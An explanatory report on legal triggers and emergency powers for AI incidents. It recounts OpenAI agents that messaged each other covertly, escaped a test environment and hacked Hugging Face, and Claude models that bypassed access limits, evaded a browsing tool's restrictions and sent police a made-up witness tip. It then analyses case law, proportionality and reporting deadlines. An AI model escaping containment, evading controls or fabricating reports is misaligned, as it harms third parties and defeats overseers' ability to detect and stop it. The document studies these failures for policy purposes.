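# Legal triggers and emergency powers for responding to AI risks that have materialised

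## Emergency powers and the AI incidents that led to calls for them

An emergency power is a legal power to act faster or more intrusively than ordinary law allows, for a limited time and under stated conditions. Governments hold such powers against epidemics, floods, failing banks and contaminated food because the usual routes, such as a consultation, a court hearing or a vote in parliament, can be too slow. In July 2026 AI models broke out of a test at one company and into another company's computers, and some US legislators proposed powers to shut down AI.

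### The five parts of an emergency power

Emergency powers vary enormously in scale but share a structure, and a small one is enough to show it. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a council food officer can close a restaurant kitchen on the spot. The power has five parts:

- The trigger, meaning the conditions that must hold before anyone may use the power. For the kitchen, this is an imminent risk of injury to health.
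- The person who decides. An authorised officer of the council can act alone, without asking a court first. Heavier powers usually belong to a minister.
- The measures allowed. The officer may forbid the use of the premises, a piece of equipment or a process, and nothing else.
- The time limit. The officer's notice lapses after three days unless the officer has applied to a magistrates' court for an order to replace it.
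- The review afterwards. The magistrates decide whether the risk was real. If it was not, or if the officer never applied to them, the council must compensate the owner for the loss.

Strict limits in some of these parts can make up for loose ones in others. One official's judgment is enough to close a business because the closure is short and the council pays compensation if the official was wrong. Without the court and the compensation, this trigger would look far too loose. So nobody can judge a proposed power over AI from its trigger alone. A minister who may act on suspicion, but only for 48 hours, could easily have less power than one who needs firm evidence but can then act indefinitely.

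### Declarations, regulations and directions

Governments act in an emergency through different legal instruments, and news reports often run them together.

A declaration is a formal finding that an emergency exists. It usually contains no orders, but it makes other powers available. For example, the US president declared a national emergency over the coronavirus in March 2020.

Emergency regulations are temporary rules that bind everyone, or everyone in a certain group. In the same month, for example, regulations barred people in England from leaving home without a reasonable excuse.

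A direction is a binding order from a minister or official to a named person or company to do or stop doing something. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department sent an order to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two of its models went offline.

A direction is the obvious instrument when a single company runs the system causing the harm, because it can be quick and applies to no one else. But it must name the company, so someone in government has to know whose system it is.

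### When a risk has materialised

A risk has materialised when the harm has happened, is happening or is imminent. Before that point, the risk is handled by ordinary regulation, meaning the rules on testing, security and record-keeping that companies follow whether or not anything has gone wrong. In a restaurant, for example, routine inspections and hygiene training manage the risk of food poisoning, while a closure notice is used when the next customer may fall ill.

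Harm that has already happened justifies emergency powers only because its cause may still be active. Once the cause is gone, an emergency power has nothing left to stop, and police, courts and insurers deal with the rest. With AI, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the cause is gone, as the events of July 2026 showed.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already selling a version of it. The other, which drove most of the activity, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The company added a week later that it had never meant to release the research model.

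The test measured how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, meaning each copy used software tools to work through its task on its own. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents that caused the incident were mostly stuck on these tasks. They left messages for one another, though they should have had no way to communicate, found a way onto the internet, and searched other companies' servers for the answers. No human directed them to do this, and it did not improve their scores.

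The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* summarised an independent review by the research institute METR, which found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. Six days would fit a count from 8 July, when the agents regained the internet access that an earlier repair had cut off.

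Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. They found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets.

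Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. An emergency shutdown order that restricted all capable models could obstruct the people repairing the damage in the same way, but on a larger scale.

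OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in when it contacted the company on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had also been attacking, though that activity had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI concluded that it was probably looking at the same incident as Hugging Face only on 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and the two companies compared notes.

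OpenAI's security team did discover the activity internally, as the disclosure of 21 July said, but only with the alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI's later chronology supports their account. It also suggests that the company might have taken even longer to make the connection if the agents had left its own systems alone.

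OpenAI has since conceded that some signals before the break-in could have prompted an earlier response. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity knocked out a piece of internal software. OpenAI took that software offline, made repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

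Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, wrote a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That period excludes the 27 June decision and the shutdown. OpenAI's admissions are probably reliable because they reflect badly on the company, but a government deciding whether to intervene would want more evidence.

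OpenAI took about ten days to shut down the models, even though it had full access to its own systems and strong reasons to hurry. It began halting the test runs soon after the alert on 19 July, and the next day it blocked the test from running and cut off the research environment's network access. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version, which the earlier sweep had missed.

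Governments mostly watched the incident. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to an official cited in Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint now that OpenAI had come forward. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models, said the same week that a model it was investigating had tried to hack the institute's test systems but had done no damage, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*

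Congress responded unusually quickly. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that a Democratic and a Republican representative introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". As far as the public record shows, no government ordered OpenAI to take any action.

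Between 16 and 20 July, the authorities could have known that an autonomous AI system had broken into an American company, Hugging Face. But Hugging Face could not tell them which model it was, or whether the attacker was using a company's hosted service or a freely downloadable model, so no government would have known whom to issue a direction to. To Hugging Face, the harm also looked finished, but the agents were still running at OpenAI and on 19 July gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

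### Anthropic's October report

The second disclosure concerned much smaller harms. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a list of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and the company's internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

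The case that drew most attention was a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, filled in the witness form and wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

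The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective ever saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). By those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police department said there was a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and called it unacceptable. The department had not known of the tip until Anthropic called, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported.

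*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic said the access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A government could also issue a direction requiring this kind of measure, which removes one dangerous ability and leaves the model running.

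An emergency order over one spam-filtered tip would be hard to justify, and a well-drafted trigger should exclude it. The delay is more worrying. Hugging Face's security team was watching for intruders and caught one within days. The Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that a witness was a language model, and might never have found out without Anthropic's call. An emergency power is of little use if only the company that caused the emergency can discover it.

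### If the company had not stopped

In both cases the company stopped once it understood what had happened. If OpenAI's managers had instead reached the same view on 20 July as their on-call staff had on 27 June, and let the tests continue, who could lawfully have ordered the company to switch its models off? Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not interfere with OpenAI's. The police could investigate a crime, but computer-crime law usually depends on intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly said he saw no malice on OpenAI's part. A judge could grant an injunction, but only after somebody had worked out whom to sue and gathered the evidence. The subcommittee's letter, sent eleven days later, asked for a briefing.

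## When a minister has reasonable grounds to believe

Suppose that in July 2026 a statute had let a minister order OpenAI to stop its tests. The minister would have had to meet the statute's trigger before signing the order, and a court might later have examined whether it was met. Such a trigger sets what the minister must believe and how sure the minister must be. Courts have decided cases on what had to be believed at least as often as on how sure the minister had to be, though arguments over drafting tend to concentrate on how sure.

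### Opinion, suspicion, belief and proof

Legal tests for official decisions form a rough ladder.

| Test | What the decision-maker needs | Where the law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion ("considers", "is satisfied") | An honest view, rationally reached | A British minister's former power to overrule a local education authority |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | An objectively supported possibility | Arrest without a warrant in England |
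| Reasonable grounds to believe | A belief that the decision-maker holds and the information objectively supports | Declaring a public order emergency in Canada |
| Balance of probabilities | A conclusion that the thing is more likely than not | Undoing a company takeover in Britain on national security grounds |

Only the balance of probabilities has a numerical threshold, which is above 50%. Courts do not put percentages on suspicion or belief. Opinion ranks lowest because it needs the least outside support, although a minister who has to hold an opinion honestly may need to be fairly sure of it. The AI Kill Switch Act uses "determines", which sets no standard of its own and reads most naturally as a form of opinion.

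A statute can set different tests for different steps. Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers examine and block company takeovers. A minister can open an investigation on reasonable suspicion that a deal may endanger national security. The minister then has 30 working days to assess the deal, and can take 45 more on a reasonable belief that the risk exists and the extra time is needed, according to the Act's explanatory notes. The test for a final order, which can force a buyer to sell, is stricter. *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* (Scott, 2026) explains that the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate. During the investigation, the minister can also make an interim order to stop the parties from pre-empting the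 result, for instance by completing the deal, without first concluding that the risk is real.

More intrusive powers therefore require a stricter test, but Parliament has not been consistent about which test a given intrusion requires. From 2005, a British minister needed only reasonable suspicion to place a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted where the person lived and whom they met. The orders that replaced control orders in 2011 required reasonable belief. Parliament raised the test to the balance of probabilities in 2015 and lowered it back to reasonable belief in 2021.

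Evidence can also take an official straight from having no grounds for suspicion to having reasonable grounds for belief. Before OpenAI and Hugging Face exchanged information on 20 July 2026, an official who had read Hugging Face's disclosure had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI agent was behind the break-in, but no reasonable grounds even to suspect OpenAI. Afterwards, anyone the companies told could reasonably have believed that OpenAI was behind it.

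### Who checks the grounds

In May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the detention of a businessman who called himself Robert Liversidge. A wartime regulation allowed detention without trial if the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked for the grounds. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused his request by four to one, holding that Anderson needed only to honestly think he had reasonable cause.

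Lord Atkin dissented. He read "reasonable cause" as a fact that a court could check, just as a doctor can check whether a man's ankle is broken, whatever the man thinks. He accused his colleagues of being more executive-minded than the executive and compared their reading to Humpty Dumpty's claim that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean. Everybody in the case agreed that the minister must actually hold the belief, but Atkin insisted that the information must also support it and that a judge decides whether it does.

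His reading slowly prevailed. In 1979 tax officers searched the homes and offices of people behind the Rossminster group, which sold tax avoidance schemes, and seized papers under a power to take anything they had reasonable cause to believe might be evidence of fraud. When the case reached the Law Lords, Lord Diplock said the majority in *Liversidge* had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". Rossminster still lost, because it could not show that the officers had lacked grounds and the tax authority did not have to reveal its evidence during the investigation. An objective test protects a company only to the extent that the court can see the government's evidence, which could be a problem for an AI developer if that evidence came from intelligence agencies.

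A minister must also look for relevant information. In 1976 the voters of Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that promised to keep the area's selective schools, and the Education Secretary ordered it to carry on with its predecessor's plan to abolish them. He could give that order if he was "satisfied" that the council was acting unreasonably, which is an opinion test. The Law Lords still ruled against him, because the facts did not support the view that no reasonable council could have acted as Tameside did. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Later judges have called this the *Tameside* duty. They let the minister decide how much inquiry is enough, unless that decision is irrational, so the inquiry can be shorter in an emergency but is still required. A minister with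 two hours cannot commission a study, but can telephone the company and ask the AI Security Institute what it knows.

Canada's courts have tried hardest to define reasonable belief. In *Mugesera* (2005), the deportation case of a Rwandan politician accused of inciting genocide, the Supreme Court of Canada held that it requires more than mere suspicion but less than the balance of probabilities, and that it must have an objective basis in compelling and credible information. *Federal Court Rules that the Government's Invocation of the Emergencies Act* (El Fakhry Tuttle, 2024) explains that a judge later added, citing the Supreme Court case *Chehil*, that the test requires probability and not mere possibility. Canadian Lawyer quotes a third version, the "point where credibly-based probability replaces suspicion". "Probability" is an odd word for a standard that can be met without showing that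 something is more likely than not. The judges seem to mean a serious likelihood, based on evidence, somewhere under 50%, but they don't specify how far under.

### An order against one bank

On 9 October 2009 the British Treasury made a direction against Bank Mellat, a privately owned bank and one of Iran's bigger commercial banks. The direction banned everyone in the UK financial sector from doing business with the bank and took effect three days later, according to UKSC Blog. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) records that the Treasury was concerned about the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme.

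The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 gave the Treasury this power if it reasonably believed that the development of nuclear weapons in a country, or something done there to help it, posed a significant risk to British interests. The measures then had to be proportionate to the risk. The required belief was about Iran rather than the bank, and it was never the weak point in the Treasury's case.

By five votes to four, the Supreme Court set the direction aside, holding that it was irrational in its choice of target and disproportionate. Ministers had told Parliament that Bank Mellat had provided services to organisations involved in the programme. By the time of the appeal, the Treasury relied mainly on a broader argument, that any Iranian bank with international business could end up financing the programme without knowing it. That argument applied equally to other Iranian banks, and the Treasury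 had left comparable ones free to trade in London. InsureReinsure (2013) reported that the Treasury could not explain why it had singled out Bank Mellat. A majority also held that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its side before acting, because nothing had made that impracticable.

In his dissent, Lord Reed divided the proportionality test into four steps. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right; the measure must be rationally connected to the aim; no less intrusive measure would work acceptably well; and the harm to the person affected must not outweigh the measure's likely benefit. The judges broadly shared this framework but disagreed about how closely to scrutinise the Treasury's decision. Lord Sumption, for the majority, made what he called "an exacting analysis" of the Treasury's factual case (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*,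 2013). Lord Reed would have given the Treasury more leeway and upheld the direction.

A government that switched off one company's AI model could repeat the Treasury's mistake. If it acted because that model had escaped and was attacking other people's servers, it would have a clear reason for targeting that model. If it acted because models of this ability are dangerous, the company would ask why its rivals' equally able models were still running. The duty to give a hearing is less of an obstacle in a real emergency, since a court would probably accept a telephone call and a few hours for a reply, or no warning at all if warning would make the harm worse. But the ruling against the Treasury came three years and eight months after its direction, and an AI company could go through several generations of models in that time.

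### Canada's emergency declaration of 2022

In Canada, a public inquiry, a trial judge and an appeal court examined the same emergency decision and disagreed. At the end of January 2022, a convoy of truck drivers and other protesters against coronavirus rules occupied the centre of Ottawa. Others blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, which carries more than $390 million of trade a day. On the morning of 14 February, police seized 14 firearms at a blockade in Coutts, Alberta, and four people faced charges of conspiracy to murder, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026).

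On the same day, the federal cabinet declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, which had replaced the War Measures Act in 1988 and had never been used. Temporary regulations banned assemblies likely to lead to a breach of the peace. They also required banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part, and banks froze about 257 accounts. Police cleared the streets of Ottawa, and the government ended the emergency after nine days.

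The Act required the cabinet to believe, on reasonable grounds, that a public order emergency existed and called for special temporary measures. The definition of such an emergency takes the phrase "threats to the security of Canada" from the law that governs CSIS, the Canadian intelligence service. In this case it meant the threat or use of serious violence against people or property for political ends. The situation also had to be one that neither the provinces nor any other Canadian law could deal with.

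The Act requires an inquiry whenever it is used. Justice Paul Rouleau's commission heard 76 witnesses, and in February 2023 he concluded that the government had met "the very high threshold", though he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and said reasonable people could disagree. He thought the cabinet could consider all the circumstances, including the weapons at Coutts and the chance of violent clashes elsewhere, and was not bound by CSIS's narrower assessment.

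Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite result in January 2024. According to El Fakhry Tuttle, Mosley found that the economic harm was "very real and concerning" but was not violence. Most provinces had been able to cope under existing laws, and local and provincial authorities were dealing with the incidents outside Ottawa. The Act was a last resort, and the cabinet could not use it just because it was convenient or might work better than the alternatives. Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously agreed, holding that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe either that there was a threat to national security or that existing laws could not deal with the situation.

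Much of the difference came from the meaning of "violence". The government argued that blocking a vital bridge could count as serious violence against property, since an unusable bridge endangers people as much as a damaged one. The appeal judges rejected this because, on that reading, a peaceful blockade of a pipeline or a railway could justify emergency rule. They also held that violence against people had to mean bodily harm. Once the economic damage was set aside, the remaining evidence was Coutts, some vague reports of assault and intimidation, and speculation about what might happen next.

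Legislators drafting powers over AI will face the same problem. An AI system can do enormous damage by non-physical means, such as locking a hospital's records or taking down a payment network. If the trigger is serious harm to people or property, a judge will have to decide, years later, whether an unusable computer system counts as such harm.

The courts also looked at what the cabinet had failed to find out. CSIS had advised that the protests did not amount to a threat to the security of Canada. The cabinet could disagree, but the appeal judges thought the advice deserved substantial weight. On 14 February the government's most senior official asked for another threat assessment, but nobody produced one before the declaration. Her memorandum to the prime minister said that a more detailed assessment would follow separately, and she later testified that no such document existed. In *Not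 Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026), the legal scholar Paul Daly, who had assisted one of the challengers, interprets the ruling as holding this failure against the government. This is a stricter form of the *Tameside* duty. On this reasoning, a minister whose own AI testing institute saw no serious danger could still act, but would need another assessment to rely on.

The government says that the courts second-guessed the cabinet with hindsight. It argues that they asked whether reasonable grounds existed, when they should have asked whether the cabinet acted reasonably in finding them. The small difference matters because, under the government's test, a belief could be reasonable even if the judges would not have formed it themselves. The complaint applies more to Mosley than to the appeal court. He acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and a fuller record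 than the cabinet's, and that he might have agreed to use the Act had he taken part in the decision. The appeal judges framed the question much as the government wanted. But they also said that thin evidence cannot support a reasonable belief, that the meaning of the statute's conditions left the cabinet no great discretion, and that the government had to justify its decision. The Attorney General of Canada particularly disputes the last point, since the challenger normally has to show that a decision was unreasonable.

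The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court of Canada that this approach "neuters" the Act, as The Canadian Press reported in *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). On 22 October 2026, the court agreed to hear the appeal, together with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. Its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) schedules written arguments into May 2027 and gives no hearing date. The Canadian position will therefore probably stay unsettled until at least the second half of 2027.

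### How far judges defer on national security

Judges are usually more willing to trust ministers about how dangerous something might become. In *Rehman* (2001), the Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani cleric whom he linked to armed militants in Kashmir. A specialist tribunal had required the government to prove its allegations to a high civil standard. The Law Lords disagreed, holding that a court can ask for proof of what somebody did, but that future danger is a judgment drawn from all the evidence together, and a minister may act on a real possibility of harm. In a postscript added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lord Hoffmann argued that such decisions should belong to people whom voters can remove.

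*Begum* (2021) confirmed this approach. Shamima Begum had left London at 15 for territory held by the Islamic State group, and in 2019 the Home Secretary removed her British citizenship. The Court of Appeal ruled that she must be let back into Britain to contest the decision, reasoning that the authorities could manage any danger by arresting or monitoring her. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that the lower court had wrongly replaced the Home Secretary's assessment of national security with its own, without any evidence for doing so.

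The courts have taken the same attitude in the takeover cases. In the first challenge under the 2021 Act, the investment group LetterOne went to the High Court to contest an order to sell the whole of Upp, a broadband company. The second challenge came from a Chinese-owned firm that had to give up its 80.2% stake in a Scottish chip designer. Both failed. *2:nil*, a note by the law firm Forsters, reports that the judges thought the government was better placed than they were to assess the risk. The order in the chip case did not contain the detailed reasons that the Act requires, but according to another law firm, Michelmores, the court upheld it because internal documents supplied them.

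The British government has won twice under a balance-of-probabilities test, while the Treasury lost over Bank Mellat and the Canadian cabinet has so far lost twice, both under the supposedly easier test of reasonable belief. These few cases suggest that the strictness of the test is a fairly poor guide to a company's chances in court. The ministers in the takeover cases had to be satisfied that there was a risk, which judges prefer not to assess for themselves. The Canadian cabinet had to believe that an emergency existed, and Parliament had defined an emergency in terms that judges felt able to interpret.

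### An order worth giving that is usually wrong

A hypothetical example shows why the difference between an emergency and a risk of one matters. A developer's monitoring system, which checks for signs that a model is out of control, has just raised an alarm. An emergency is under way in 1 of every 500 cases the system checks. It detects 90% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other cases.

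In 50,000 cases there would be 100 real emergencies, and the system would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 998 false alarms among the other 49,900. Of 1,088 alarms, then, 90 are real, which is about 8.3%. As a formula:

(0.9 × 0.002) ÷ (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998) ≈ 0.083

Real emergencies are so rare that about eleven in twelve alarms are false, even from a system that detects nine in ten emergencies.

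Suppose that shutting the model down costs £200 million, whether or not the alarm is real. If it is real, the shutdown has a 60% chance of averting £5 billion of harm, an expected benefit of £3 billion. The expected benefit of acting exceeds the cost when the chance of a real emergency is above 200 ÷ 3,000, or about 6.7%. At 8.3%, or about one in twelve, the minister should act. Twelve such orders would cost £2.4 billion. On average, one would respond to a real emergency and save £3 billion, while the other eleven would shut down a model because of a false alarm.

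Whether the law would allow the order depends mainly on what the minister has to believe.

| Test | "An emergency exists" | "There is a serious risk of an emergency" |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | No, if the minister is honest | Yes |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Probably | Yes |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | No | Yes |
| Balance of probabilities | No | Yes |

A minister who understands the figures believes that there probably isn't an emergency but that it would be foolish to take the chance. The order therefore fails a reasonable-belief test without any need to examine the evidence, because the minister doesn't believe that an emergency exists. It fails an opinion test for the same reason, although opinion is the lowest standard. A suspicion test probably allows the order, since 8.3% is a possibility with an objective basis, but no court has said how small a possibility is enough.

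If the trigger is about risk, the minister can make the order under all four tests. The minister can be almost certain that there is a one-in-twelve chance of disaster, which meets even the balance of probabilities. A trigger that requires proof of a risk can therefore be easier to satisfy than one that requires only a reasonable belief in an emergency. The table assumes that a court would call 8.3% a serious risk, which seems likely with £5 billion at stake.

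There is always some risk of an emergency, so a trigger that requires only "risk" is always met. Before the alarm went off, the chance of an emergency was already 0.2%, and a minister could have acted on that unless the trigger included a word such as "serious" or "imminent". Under a trigger about risk, the proportionality requirement has to stop most bad orders, as it stopped the one against Bank Mellat.

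### The case for a higher test, and for a lower one

Those who want a high test can point out that nobody knows the real numbers. There have been too few AI emergencies to give a base rate, and small changes in the inputs can change the decision. If the false alarm rate is 3% instead of 2%, the chance that the alarm is real drops to about 5.7% and the shutdown is no longer worth it. The estimate of harm is even easier to distort. A minister who replaces £5 billion with £500 billion lowers the break-even point to about 0.07%, which is below the base rate in the example, and could then justify shutting down the model with no alarm at all. A minister would find it much harder to get around a requirement to believe that an emergency exists. Frequent mistaken orders would also do damage that the example leaves out. Hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would lose it unnecessarily, and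 developers might become slower to report alarms if a report usually led to a shutdown.

But the evidence for a firm belief may arrive only with the harm. OpenAI's own on-call staff saw the alert of 27 June 2026 and did not stop the run. A minister shown the same alert could hardly have claimed to believe there was an emergency, though the break-in was only two weeks away. The company also holds most of the evidence, so a high test gives it a reason to look less closely or share less. And a court can compensate a company for a mistaken shutdown, but it cannot undo irreversible harm from a missed emergency. The Attorney General of Canada makes the related argument that people who must decide in real time on limited information need a standard that allows for those conditions.

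The lower test is better for the first few hours, mostly because a second check of the evidence is so valuable. Suppose an independent check, as accurate as the alarm, takes a day. If the £200 million is the price of ten days offline, pausing the model for that day costs about £20 million. That is worth paying at any chance of an emergency above roughly 0.7%, provided the pause holds off the harm while the check runs. If the check also signals an emergency, the chance that the emergency is real rises from 8.3% to about 80%, and the minister could honestly believe that an emergency existed and prove it on the balance of probabilities. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.9%, and nine more days offline would cost far more than they could be expected to save. The check has to be truly independent, because two monitors reading the same logs may share a mistake.

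## What can be ordered at short notice, and whether it can be carried out

A minister could order a one-day pause. Milder orders could demand a company's logs or close a few accounts, and harsher ones could take a data centre off the internet or cut its electricity. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts such measures by intervention level, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control over it and may not be the company that developed the model. A direction has to reach the owner, since nobody else can carry it out.

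### The measures, from mildest to most drastic

| Measure | Who holds the control | Speed | What else it disrupts | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Developer, cloud provider | Hours | Staff time in the middle of a crisis | Secrets, once shared, stay shared |
| Preserve weights and logs | Developer, cloud provider | Hours | Storage, and routine deletion of personal data | Yes |
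| Suspend accounts | Developer, or a company reselling the model | Minutes | Innocent users who share the account | Yes |
| Disable a capability, such as web browsing | Developer | Minutes if a switch exists, days if not | Every product that relies on it | Yes |
| Throttle | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes | All users, who wait longer or get less | Yes |
| Return to an earlier model | Developer | Hours | Software tuned to the newer model | Yes |
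| Withdraw public access | Developer and resellers | Hours | Every customer | Yes, except for the lost work |
| Stop the model running | Everyone who runs a copy | Hours to days | Internal research as well as customers | Yes, if somebody kept the weights |
| Disconnect a data centre | Data centre operator | Hours | Every other tenant | Mostly |
| Block network traffic | Internet providers and exchanges | Hours to days | Other services at the same addresses | Yes |
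| Cut power | Utility or grid operator | Days or longer, if it needs a court order | Other tenants, and possibly the local grid | Mostly, with some risk of lost data and damaged equipment |

The speeds are rough estimates that assume owners have prepared and want to comply. The ranking is also approximate, because most levels have a narrow version and a broad one. As Feldgoise and colleagues point out, a network block can cover one address or many, and a hardware measure can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Blocking a single address would disrupt far less than withdrawing a popular model, even though the block comes lower in the table.

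### Information first

Every measure other than a demand for information depends on facts that a government usually lacks, such as which model is involved, where copies of it are running and who relies on it. Such a demand may force a company to reveal trade secrets, but no customer loses any service, so a statute can set a low threshold for making one.

The trigger must also let ministers question companies that nobody suspects. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, nobody yet had grounds to suspect OpenAI. A minister could still have sent the few companies that run frontier models the times and addresses of the attacking connections and asked them to search their logs. That might have exposed the link several days before OpenAI and Hugging Face compared what they knew.

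Without such a power, governments depend on developers to notice trouble and report it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Developers' monitoring can miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitors ten times each. Half of the attacks were missed all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. The published results are from a test with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's current monitors may do better.

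Several laws and proposals set deadlines for reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, and California's SB 53 already gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, argues for 24 hours in every case, so that a government agency can coordinate containment. A federal proposal would allow seven days to report to a federal department, which would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages*).

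All these time limits run from when the company learns of an incident, so the start date matters as much as the length. For the break-in of 11 to 13 July, the time could have started with the alert that OpenAI's staff examined on 27 June, or only when the company recognised its own agents on 20 July.

| Deadline | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
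| 24 hours (Ortega's proposal) | 28 June | 21 July |
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 23 July |
| Seven days (federal proposal) | 4 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

If the reporting deadlines ran from 20 July, even the shortest would have produced a report a week after the break-in ended. If they ran from 27 June, three of the four would have given the government at least a week's warning, while California's would have expired in the middle of the attack. Requiring companies to report early warning signs would therefore help more than shortening a 72-hour deadline to 24 hours.

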